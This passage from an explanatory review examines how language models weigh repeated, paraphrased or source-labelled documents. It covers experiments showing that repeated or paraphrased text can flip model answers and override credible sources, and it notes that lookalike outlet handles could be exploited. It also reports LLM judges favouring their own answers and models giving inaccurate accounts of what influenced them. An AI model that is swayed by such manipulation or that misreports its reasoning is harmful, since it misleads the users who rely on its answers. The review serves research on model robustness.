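A model reading search results has much the same problem as these readers, since several passages may make the same argument in different words. Naphade compared such paraphrases with arguments that really differ, using the GroupQA dataset. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's 1,635 questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, on 95 topics. Google searches supplied the 15,058 documents, and two other models labelled which answer each document supported.

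The main test used a random sample of 200 of these questions. Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that supported the opposite answer. Depending on the condition, these were either different documents from the web or GPT-4o's rewordings of a single document. An answer "flipped" if it changed from yes to no or from no to yes. For the answers that flipped, Naphade also recorded the average number of documents this took.

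| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Documents needed | Flipped by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases can flip more answers than distinct documents and still seem to take longer, because the averages include only answers that flipped. Out of 1,000 questions, Llama would flip 629 answers after an average of 1.27 distinct documents, and 698 after an average of 1.67 paraphrases. If paraphrases flipped the same 629 answers just as quickly, the other 69 would only have to take an average of 5.3 paraphrases to raise the overall average to 1.67. The same calculation gives 5.7 for DeepSeek, 6.5 for Gemini and 8.4 for Qwen, all within the limit of ten.

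The larger average number of paraphrases needed doesn't show that each paraphrase is weaker, because a few answers that flip late would also raise the average. Naphade's curves for Llama show distinct documents ahead after one or two documents and paraphrases ahead later. But with only one document, neither condition contains repetition, so a difference at that point must come from the particular documents, the rewording or chance.

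Paraphrases may also have taken the lead later simply because there were more of them. GroupQA averages only 4.5 documents per question for yes and 4.7 for no, so many questions cannot have ten distinct documents on the opposing side, whereas GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as the test required. Naphade does not report giving both conditions the same number of documents for each question. If the distinct documents often ran out after four or five, the paraphrases had more chances to change an answer after that point, which is when they took the lead.

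The distinct documents also varied in quality, and the models that labelled them rated three-quarters as weak evidence. One "no" document on whether diamond mining helps local economies was little more than a bibliography entry for a paper about Liberia. Adding several documents like this increases variety but gives a model hardly any more reason to change its answer. A fairer test would compare independent documents of equal strength with an equal number of paraphrases.

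Some of these differences could also be due to chance. With 200 questions, a difference between two such percentages has a margin of error of about 9 points if the conditions are treated as separate samples, and only Gemini's difference of 12 points is clearly larger. Both conditions used the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise, but Naphade gives no confidence intervals for it.

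The results therefore support only the claim that several rewordings of one document, with no opposing document in the context, can change at least as many answers as the distinct documents a search happens to return. This is narrower than Naphade's claim that repetition changes models' answers more than diversity does. It is still a problem for anyone relying on the answers, because a model that gave proper weight to independence should be swayed more by good documents that reach the same conclusion separately than by rewordings of one document.

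It is less clear whether the models were wrong to give the paraphrases any weight, because Naphade did not tell them that the documents had one origin. The calculation for reports of unknown origin would justify some extra confidence. But the paraphrases made the same points from the same document, which should have made a common origin seem much more likely than for passages with different arguments. Giving them as much weight as distinct documents is therefore hard to defend.

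When Naphade began with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often, and additional paraphrases lost their influence faster. Distinct documents now had more effect than paraphrases on Llama, though paraphrases still had more effect on the smaller models in some conditions. This setup is closer to the Aldmoor case, where one page gives 1974, and the results suggest that showing a model both sides can help it resist repetition.

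A changed answer is also not necessarily worse. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites other work from the same year in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while diverse documents improved it a lot. This is compatible with paraphrases changing answers, because they can push a model towards the answer in one document, right or wrong, without making it more likely to answer correctly.

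### Do reasoning and size help?

Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step about the evidence changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. The models had already answered before they got this instruction, so they may have been defending their first answers. We can therefore infer little from this test about whether models would notice the repetition if they reasoned before answering. Naphade also did not ask the models to check whether the documents shared a source.

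The models' own accounts of what influenced them were also unreliable. Naphade asked Llama which document would affect its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one for 26% of questions. This was better than guessing, which would succeed about 11% of the time with about nine documents per question, but Llama was still usually wrong. A model's reply about whether it relied on a repeated document therefore deserves little trust.

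Naphade also reports that documents affect large models far less than small ones. The measure, called plasticity, is the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" across questions. Naphade gives 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference.

These numbers do not seem to come from that formula. Llama's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 without documents to 0.688 with them, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.551 to 0.629. The reported plasticities are close to these differences, 0.007 and 0.078. A difference between averages lets rises and falls cancel out, which the formula is meant to prevent. If half of a model's probabilities rose by 0.2 and half fell by 0.2, its plasticity would be 0.2 but its average probability would not change. Llama changed its answer on 12.1% of questions when it read the full sets of documents, which seems unlikely if its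 probabilities moved by an average of less than one percentage point.

Naphade's separate analysis of ten Llama and Qwen models gives more plausible values. It fits the curve 0.180 · *x*^(−0.097), where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, a drop of roughly a fifth. It explains less than half of the variation between models and is based on 100 questions. Larger models in these two families may be somewhat less influenced by documents, but there is no good evidence here of a tenfold difference. Plasticity also doesn't measure the effect of repetition, since a model can resist all documents without being any better at recognising copies.

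### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

Jin and colleagues reported in 2024, before GroupQA, that models answering from retrieved text tend to trust the evidence that appears most often. In GroupQA, when the models read the full sets of documents, they agreed with the majority on 68% to 73% of questions. Following the majority is sensible only if the documents are independent.

A user could correct for this if the model mentioned the disagreement. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested whether models do so in long texts. They adapted a common test in which a model must find one fact, the "needle", hidden in a long document. Their version hides three conflicting claims and varies their position, their frequency and the relevance of the surrounding text. The models almost always chose one answer without signalling any uncertainty.

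Naphade's models, by contrast, detected conflicts between documents at least 89.8% of the time, probably because Naphade asked them about the documents' positions. In a talk, Kurfali (2026) separates tasks that warn a model to look for contradictions from ordinary questions that do not. He calls it "conflict blindness" when a model gives one answer that part of its context supports and leaves out the evidence against it.

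Conflict blindness is harder for a user to catch than an invented answer. If a model replies that Aldmoor Instruments was founded in 1968, the user can check one of the pages and find that year there. Nothing in the reply would prompt them to look for the page that gives 1974, or to notice that the two pages that give 1968 have the same text.

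## Repetition against a more credible source

Readers often know something about the source of a claim, and that can matter more than how often the claim appears. Suppose the official company register lists Aldmoor Instruments as founded in 1974, while one anonymous social media account posts twice that it was founded in 1968. The second post adds no evidence to the first, so a reader who trusts the register more than the account should still choose 1974. In experiments, both people and language models sometimes favour the repeated claim.

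### Remembering who said it

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) used one truthful voice and one lying voice to separate two influences on belief. The first is memory for the source, which lets a person deliberately reject a statement they remember hearing from the liar. The second is the familiarity of the statement, which can raise belief whether or not the person wants it to.

For a statement from the truthful speaker, both influences favour the answer "true". For a statement from the liar, they pull in opposite directions, and only familiarity can lead someone to call it true. Let *R* be the probability that a person remembers the source, and *F* the probability that they call a familiar statement true when they don't. The expected shares of "true" answers are then

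truthful speaker: *R* + (1 − *R*) · *F*

liar: (1 − *R*) · *F*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *R*, and dividing the second by 1 − *R* gives *F*. For example, if people call 64% of the truthful speaker's statements true and 54% of the liar's, then *R* is 0.10 and *F* is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. If the same people call 50% of new statements true, they are 4 percentage points more likely to call a statement true after hearing it from a known liar. With *F* at 0.60, this gain disappears once people remember the source of one statement in six.

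In the experiment, the liar's statements still seemed truer than new ones unless the sources were especially memorable. Begg and colleagues also found that familiarity and memory for the source influenced people's answers independently. When people had less deliberate control over their answers, memory for the source had less influence, but familiarity had as much as before.

Law (1998) found that memory matters in the same way for marketing claims, such as one that British Airways had flown the most transcontinental passengers. Participants read that each claim came from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the claims without seeing the sources. They rated claims from trustworthy sources as truer than those from untrustworthy ones only if they remembered the source. If they had forgotten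 it, even claims from untrustworthy sources seemed truer than new claims.

### When the source stays in view

People reading news online usually see the source beside the claim, so they don't have to remember it. The researchers who found that pictures had no effect on belief in statements from experts and laypeople then studied this situation in three experiments that added repetition.

In the first of these, 91 students in Oslo rated how interesting they found 30 statements shown without sources. They then rated the truth of those statements and 30 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. This time, some statements carried the name of an expert source, such as the University of Oslo, and others the name of a layperson with an unrelated job. In the second experiment, 64 participants in Mannheim saw news headlines from well-known or invented outlets in a layout like Facebook's. The third had 80 participants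 and added headlines that contradicted earlier ones. For example, someone who had read that Turkey produces 70% of the world's hazelnuts might later read that Italy does.

The table compares how much the average truth rating rose with a more credible source and with repetition.

| Sources compared | More credible source | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and laypeople | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Real and invented news outlets | +0.47 | +0.25 |
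| Real and invented outlets, with some contradictory headlines | +0.28 | +0.54 |

In all three experiments, repetition raised ratings by about the same amount however credible the source was, so the effects of repetition and credibility added up. The samples were too small to rule out a slight interaction, but a large one is unlikely. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) had also found that the effects of advice and repetition add up, in an earlier experiment where fictitious advisers of stated accuracy called statements true or false.

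Whether repetition or source credibility has the larger effect varies between experiments. In the third experiment, participants rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones. The researchers suggest that sources stood out more in the first two experiments, where some statements had no source. The contradictory headlines might also have drawn participants' attention to whether a headline matched an earlier one.

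Participants rated contradictory headlines 3.14 on average and new ones 3.37, and the drop was about the same for real and invented outlets. The referential theory predicts this drop, but participants took the test straight after the first reading, so they may have remembered the earlier version. Either way, someone who had first read 1968 on social media might find 1974 slightly less believable, even when they read it in the official register.

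### Measuring source preference in models

The participants in these experiments rated one claim at a time. Schuster and colleagues instead showed language models two conflicting claims, each with its source, and had them choose between the two. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables from descriptions of 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers also invented the sources, so that the models could not rely on the reputations of real outlets. The sources included government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers named after fictional towns, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and people with common American names. In a check, every model identified the type of source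 at least 98% of the time.

Source preference is the change in a model's answer caused by naming the sources:

source preference = *P*(*A* with sources named) − *P*(*A* without sources).

*P*(*A*) is the probability of answer A as a share of the total for A and B. Suppose a model gives 1968 a probability of 0.48 when neither table has a source, and 0.36 when the 1968 table names a social media user and the 1974 table names the company register. The model then prefers the register to the user by 12 percentage points. Its answer would be 1974 in both cases, so a source preference can exist without changing the written answer.

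The subtraction removes any preference for one of the two values that is unrelated to the source. The models that leaned most towards the first or the second table tended to show weaker source preferences, even though every pair was shown in both orders. Schuster and colleagues therefore think their figures understate how much the source matters.

### How the models ranked sources

On average across all pairs, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, with little difference between named people and social media users. The overall ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or replaced the answer letters with numbers.

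All the models also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Part of this preference came from the label itself. When Schuster and colleagues removed the label and a mention of sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favoured tables attributed to institutions, though less strongly, and only some still favoured those attributed to individuals.

The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check whether any large number would have the same effect, Schuster and colleagues changed the label on the circulation figures to "Article ID", and the preference for the larger number disappeared. An individual's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

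Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor substitute for testing it on conflicting sources. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods in 195 combinations of model and source pair. Asking directly produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 of them and reversed the preference in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured tables from younger people over those from older people in the conflict tests, but picked the older people as more credible when asked.

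A fixed ranking of source types is only a rough guide to which source is right. As Schuster and colleagues point out, Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. But favouring an official register seems sensible for a date of birth or a company's founding year.

### Two reports against one

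Schuster and colleagues then gave the less credible side an advantage. In each of three tests, the conflicting claim came from one government source, and they varied how the social media claim appeared:

- two different accounts, each with its own copy of the table;
- two different accounts named above a single table;
- one account, with its table shown twice.

For each test, they measured how far the models' preference moved from its value when one social media account contradicted one government source. The table gives the average shifts, in percentage points, by the number of accounts and the number of copies.

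| | One account named | Two accounts named |
|---|---|---|
| Table shown once | starting point | 6.17 |
| Table shown twice | 30.04 | 33.90 |

A second copy of the table moved the preference by about 30 points with one account and about 28 with two. A second account moved it by only 4 to 6 points. If the models had been counting sources, two accounts above one table should have had nearly the same effect as two accounts with a table each, and showing one account's table twice should have had no effect.

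Whenever the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. They still favoured the government's table when the social media table appeared once with two names above it. If a model gives the register's year a probability of 55% and the account's year 45%, a shift of 30 points towards the account's year changes these to 25% and 75%.

The second account may matter even less than the table suggests. Schuster and colleagues averaged the size of each shift regardless of its direction, so the 6.17-point average could include models that moved away from the claim with two names.

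They conclude that the models prefer repeated text, but a model that counted tables and ignored the names above them would give the same results. A second name in a heading is also easier to overlook than a second table with a dozen rows. Rewording the second copy could separate these explanations. The effect should shrink if it comes from repeated wording and stay about the same if the models count tables. Naphade found that paraphrases of a document can also change models' answers, which suggests that exact repetition is not essential, at least in prose.

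The shift of 33.90 points for two accounts is hard to justify as a response to evidence. Two strangers who post identical tables about a person, down to the weight and eye colour, probably copied one another or the same source.

Repetition can reverse even a strong preference for government sources. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest Gemma model, preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points, which a modest repetition effect could reverse. But it preferred government tables to unsourced ones by 29.6 points, and repeating the unsourced table shifted that preference by 45.9 points, putting the unsourced table about 16 points ahead.

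The government's name must still have offset part of the effect of repetition, since the models preferred the repeated table more strongly when neither side had a source. Source and repetition also each had an effect in the human experiments, but repetition outweighed the source in only one case out of three there, whereas it did so every time in the models. The difference may be due to the tasks, since people rated claims from memory of an earlier reading, while the models' input contained both copies.

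### What the test leaves out

The models had to choose A or B without first reasoning step by step. A model allowed to reason might detect that two tables have the same account name, and it might also mention the conflict in its answer.

When the sources were named and models could also choose "Can't be answered", most still gave that option little probability. Among the larger models, naming the sources raised the option's average probability from 46% to 56% in Qwen2.5-14B but lowered it from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5-32B. Most models ranked the sources as they had without the option, so the ranking does not depend on a forced choice. Schuster and colleagues did not combine this option with repetition, so flips from government to social media might be less common when models can decline to answer.

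The researchers used tables to keep writing style from affecting the result, and made both values equally plausible. Real documents differ in style, detail and plausibility, and any of these differences might outweigh the effect of a second copy. Copying is also easier to spot in a table than in two long articles that share a few paragraphs.

### Instructions and training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models in the prompt to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not let "simple repetition of information" influence the choice. This strengthened the models' original source preferences, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking.

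The instruction worked better against one account shown twice than against two accounts with one table each. This suggests that models can make some use of the account names when a prompt draws attention to them. The instruction combined advice about credibility with advice about repetition, so the experiment does not show which part helped.

They then tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. They used two versions of Gemma-3-4B: a "teacher" that stayed unchanged and a "student" that they trained. Each training example was a pair of prompts about the same conflict, one with each table shown once and the other with one table repeated at random. The training minimised

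0.2 · *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 · *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition. Neither term specifies which answer is correct.

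Schuster and colleagues trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 entities, with newspapers and named people as sources. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources absent from its training. They also added a prompt telling it to consider the sources' credibility. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

| | Government against no source | Government against social media |
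|---|---|---|
| Preference for government, before | 29.6 | 3.4 |
| Preference for government, after | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| Shift from repetition, before | 45.9 | 33.2 |
| Shift from repetition, after | 9.55 | 7.2 |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In the second, the effect fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government grew. If the remaining shifts still favour the repeated table, the government's table would now lead a repeated table with no source by about 12 points and a repeated social media table by about 2. Before the training, it would have trailed them by about 16 and 30 points respectively.

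These figures measure the combined effect of the training and the prompt in one small model, so they do not show how much the training would achieve alone. After training, the model also responded to two accounts with a table each more like it responded to two accounts above one table. That is an improvement if the second account copied the first, but a drawback if each had looked up the date independently. All the repeated tables were identical, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned to ignore copies or to ignore agreement in general.

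Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates before the model reads them would also have worked in their experiment. But software that ignores the source when removing duplicates may keep the wrong copy. If a social media account copied its table from the company register, deleting the register's version would leave the true claim supported only by the less credible source.

### Preferences among real sources

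Giving sources invented names isolates the effect of their type, but a real search returns outlets with established reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. Most of the models were small, and two were the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In one test, a model read two versions of a news story that had the same meaning but named different outlets, and chose which version had higher journalistic standards. This measures which label a model favours, not which of two conflicting facts it accepts, so the results are not directly comparable with those for invented sources. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

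The models' preferences also varied with the subject rather than following a fixed ranking of sources. They recommended papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons involving electronics and 51% of those involving groceries. Their choices were not always sensible. For papers in computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

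A source's reputation can also matter only if the model recognises the source. GPT-4.1-nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such differences by inventing names or handles that resemble those of a trusted outlet.

Khan and colleagues tested whether labels outweigh content, using coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects articles from the left, centre and right of American politics. For each event, a model read one article from each group and picked one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more when the outlets' names were shown than when they were hidden. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices shifted with them, and right-leaning articles were picked more often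 under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Instructions worked much better when the models chose between sellers on Amazon. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-nano picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Apparently, a prompt can direct a model towards a stated criterion more easily than it can remove an existing preference. The instruction about repetition combined both aims to some extent, which may be why it only partly worked.

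Khan and colleagues did not establish where the preferences come from. They counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News, which ranked low, appeared with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Later training seems to matter too, because two models built from the same Llama base model had clearly different preferences.

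They also did not repeat any articles, so it remains unknown whether repeating an article from an obscure site could make it outweigh a BBC report as easily as a repeated post outweighed an invented registry. Adding a second copy of one article to the AllSides test would help answer this, since the models' choices with and without the outlets' names are already known.

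## Perplexity as a model's counterpart of fluency

Researchers looking for a counterpart of fluency in language models usually measure perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ in turn,

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, the fourth root of that is about 0.224, and the perplexity is 1/0.224, or 4.47. If the same four tokens appear again and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the second copy is 1/0.9, or 1.11.

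*Micro-Act* (2025), a paper on conflicts between documents and models' knowledge, interprets perplexity as the number of options a model effectively chooses between at each step. In the example, that number falls from between four and five to just over one. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of exactly one.

A text's perplexity depends on which model computes it. *Micro-Act* uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to score texts that other models read. This gives every text one fixed score, but wording that is hard for GPT-2 to predict may be easy for a newer model. Perplexity also depends on what comes before the text. A page about Aldmoor Instruments and its reprint have the same perplexity if a researcher scores each alone. The reprint becomes easier to predict only when the model has read the original first.

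### Why a second copy is easy to predict

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts repeated text well partly because of attention heads called induction heads. At each token, an attention head passes on information from some of the earlier tokens. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how two kinds of attention head work together to continue a repeated sequence.

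Suppose a model has read "Aldmoor Instruments dates from 1968" and has now reached "dates from" in the reprint, and that the year is a single token. A head in an early layer has attached to each token a record of the one before it, so "1968" carries a record of "from". An induction head in a later layer attends to "1968" because its record matches the current token, "from", and makes "1968" more probable as the next token.

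This mechanism complicates the comparison with people, because the fluency account treats ease of processing as the cause of belief. In a model, copying could make the reprint easy to predict and also directly raise the probability of answering "1968", because the question resembles earlier text that was followed by "1968". Low perplexity would then accompany the preference for 1968 without causing it.

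Copying the next token does not fully explain repetition bias either. The models tested by Schuster and colleagues answered with a letter that stood for a value, and those tested by Naphade answered yes or no. An induction head could retrieve the repeated value, but other parts of the network had to turn it into an answer. Those parts might respond to how often a value appeared, to how predictable the text was, or to something else.

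### Predictable text and the feeling of ease

Perplexity is a number that researchers calculate, whereas processing fluency includes a feeling that people can notice, discount or learn to distrust. A model must compute a probability for each token, but it need not track how well it predicted a passage or use that information when it answers. It might learn to do both, but a low perplexity score would not show that it had.

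Some of the experiments on people have no equivalent in plain text. Pale print and a foreign accent make a statement harder to see or hear, but neither changes the tokens a model receives. Misspellings would be a closer match, although they may also suggest a careless source. Rhyme is easier to test in a model, which can read rhyming and unrhymed versions of the same saying.

Exposure in training also has a surprisingly small effect on perplexity. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested whether a model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reveals that a literary sentence was in its training data. The evidence was strong only for sentences with about a thousand or more copies, which were mostly famous opening lines, quotations and verses. A single copy in the training data had too small an effect for this test to detect, whereas one in the context can make the next copy much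 easier to predict. Perplexity therefore matches human fluency better when the repetition happens in the context.

Research on text generation uses the word "fluency" differently, usually to mean natural, grammatical writing. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found no correlation between perplexity and fluency in this sense. They used several methods to make models write about chosen topics, and had another model rate the fluency of the writing. Some models fell into predictable but badly written loops, such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", while others produced well-written, original sentences that were hard to predict.

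A correlation of zero could mask a curved relationship, in which very predictable and very surprising texts both tend to be poor. The result is also only a limited objection to treating perplexity as a counterpart of processing fluency, because a person might read the sentence about carrots very easily and still think it badly written.

Low perplexity can also reflect knowledge. In BrainBench, a test based on neuroscience abstracts, a model compares an original abstract with an altered one. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. This method makes sense only if a model that has learned the field assigns lower perplexity to real results than to altered ones. If it does, favouring low-perplexity text is reasonable, just as it can be reasonable for people to trust statements that are easy to process.

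But predictable text can still contain errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly.

Perplexity averages over tokens, which makes this less surprising. Suppose a page has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, so the page's perplexity is 1.11. If the probability of the founding year alone drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, even though the founding year is the page's main claim. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring perplexity token by token in pairs of texts that differ only slightly.

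### Which web pages win

Wan and colleagues tested whether predictable pages win real conflicts. For each passage from their Google searches, they calculated a win-rate:

win-rate = comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer / all comparisons with opposing passages.

Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown to the model in both orders. For example, if a passage linking aspartame to cancer is paired with six passages that deny the link, there are 12 comparisons. If the model answers "yes" in nine of them, the passage's win-rate is 75%.

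For LLaMA-2 Chat, the data contained 238 questions and 2,208 passages, of which 912 had enough opponents. The other models were Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4, all from 2023. Wan and colleagues instructed the models to use only the information in the two passages. They compared the win-rates with six properties of the passages.

| Property of the passage | Relation to win-rate |
|---|---|
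| Readability, from the length of words and sentences | None |
| Number of different words | None |
| Perplexity, measured with GPT-2 | Small, and varied between models |
| Positive sentiment | Small, and varied between models |
| Longest run of words shared with the question | Positive, but weaker than similarity of meaning |
| Similarity of meaning to the question | Strong, except in GPT-4 |

LLaMA-2 slightly favoured passages with low perplexity. Readability, which is arguably closer to what makes a text easy for people, made no difference in any model. The exception for GPT-4 deserves little weight because its analysis used only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

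The weak result for perplexity is inconclusive. The perplexity scores came from GPT-2, and different passages may have been more predictable to the tested models. Real passages also differ in argument, topic and evidence, any of which could hide a modest effect of perplexity.

Wan and colleagues also edited the passages that supported "yes", mostly with Claude Instant. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective had no effect or lowered the win-rate. Making a passage more relevant to the question raised the win-rate substantially. Even adding a first line that stated that the text was about the question, followed by the question, was enough to do this.

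One of the relevance edits added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, for example that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds. This sentence repeated the claim if the passage already made it, or gave the model a clearer answer if the passage was vague. Either effect could raise the win-rate without making the passage more relevant.

None of the edits was designed to change perplexity, but rewriting by a model usually lowers it. A strong preference for predictable text should therefore have helped the passages that Claude rewrote in a new style, but they did no better than the control. This is indirect evidence against such a preference, and it is weak because the rewriting also changed tone and content.

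Relevance may also involve a kind of predictability that the GPT-2 scores don't measure. The prompt placed both passages before the question, so a passage containing the question's words would have made the question easier to predict. Models might favour a passage for that reason even if the passage itself was hard to predict. Researchers could test this by measuring the perplexity of the question after each passage.

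The models rated each passage's credibility from 1 to 5, but these ratings had little to do with which passages they preferred. Ratings of a single statement, like those in the experiments on illusory truth, may therefore be a poor predictor of which of two documents a model will choose.

### Fluent passages that contradict what a model knows

More recent experiments use false passages that read smoothly, but they do not vary perplexity alone. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on false statements about facts they had learned, such as capital cities. One version put a false statement directly before the question, and another used a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by 0.01 to 0.57 (median 0.19).

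This result concerns the answer to a factual question, so it is closer to belief than a rating of style is. But the passage was longer and more detailed than the single statement, and elaborating a claim usually means repeating it. The passage's extra influence could come from repetition or apparent support as easily as from fluency.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model given one fluent passage that contradicted its knowledge changed its answer about 96% of the time. Models change their answers less often when researchers take an existing passage and replace only a name. The paper attributes this to the rest of the passage, which still fits the original name.

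Suppose a page says that Aldmoor was founded in 1968, the year before the first Moon landing, and someone changes 1968 to 1974. The new year would be hard to predict because it contradicts the rest of the page, and a reader would be justified in trusting the page less for that reason. But perplexity cannot show whether a passage is hard to predict because it contradicts itself or only because it is worded unusually.

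*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models to judge whether answers were correct, showing them the reasoning behind each answer. When the researchers disrupted the flow of the reasoning by inserting factual statements, almost all the models accepted fewer answers. The paper concludes that smooth reasoning helps mislead models into accepting answers. However, misplaced facts are also a sign of confused reasoning, so a model could reasonably become more doubtful without relying on how easy the text was to predict.

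### Models as judges of answers

Developers often use one language model to compare the answers of others. Such judges tend to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024) propose that this happens because those answers have low perplexity.

They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared replies from two models. For each pair, they computed the difference in perplexity under the judging model, then compared how often the judge and the human raters preferred each reply. Four of the six models in the main analysis favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a further test.

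The comparison with people matters because predictable replies might simply be better. If that were the whole explanation, people should favour them as much as the models do. When Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs with similar differences in perplexity, whether a reply was the judge's own also made little difference in four of the six models. This fits their proposal, but they measured the perplexity of existing replies and did not vary it. A judge might instead favour a style it learned to treat as good, and replies in that style would also have low perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both response style and the data used for later training can influence self-preference.

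Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference in eight judges and found it strongest in GPT-4, but they could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 points probably overstates its favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, and some of the votes for the other reply may have been close calls or matters of taste, so an accurate judge could also side with GPT-4 in many of those cases.

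In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to translated exam questions in 15 languages. The two answers were often in different languages, and most models favoured English ones. To find out whether perplexity explained this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judging model's own style, then calculated perplexity only over the words that differed between the answers. This largely avoids the problem that one improbable claim has little effect on the perplexity of a long text.

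M-Prometheus-14B, a model built to judge text in many languages, tended to choose the more predictable answer. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, it preferred an English answer more strongly when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to the analysis improved predictions of the model's preferences most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

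Perplexity therefore does not seem to explain all of the language bias, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their perplexity measure could exaggerate the contribution of language. Even the correlation with perplexity may not be a bias, because a model that has learned the correct answer will usually assign it lower perplexity and also choose it. Knowledge could therefore produce the whole correlation, even if perplexity has no effect on the model's choice.

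### Text written by models

Model-written text usually has lower perplexity than human writing, so a preference for it could be a preference for predictable text. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models two passages with conflicting answers, one retrieved by a search and one written by a model. The models tended to follow the model-written passage even when it was wrong.

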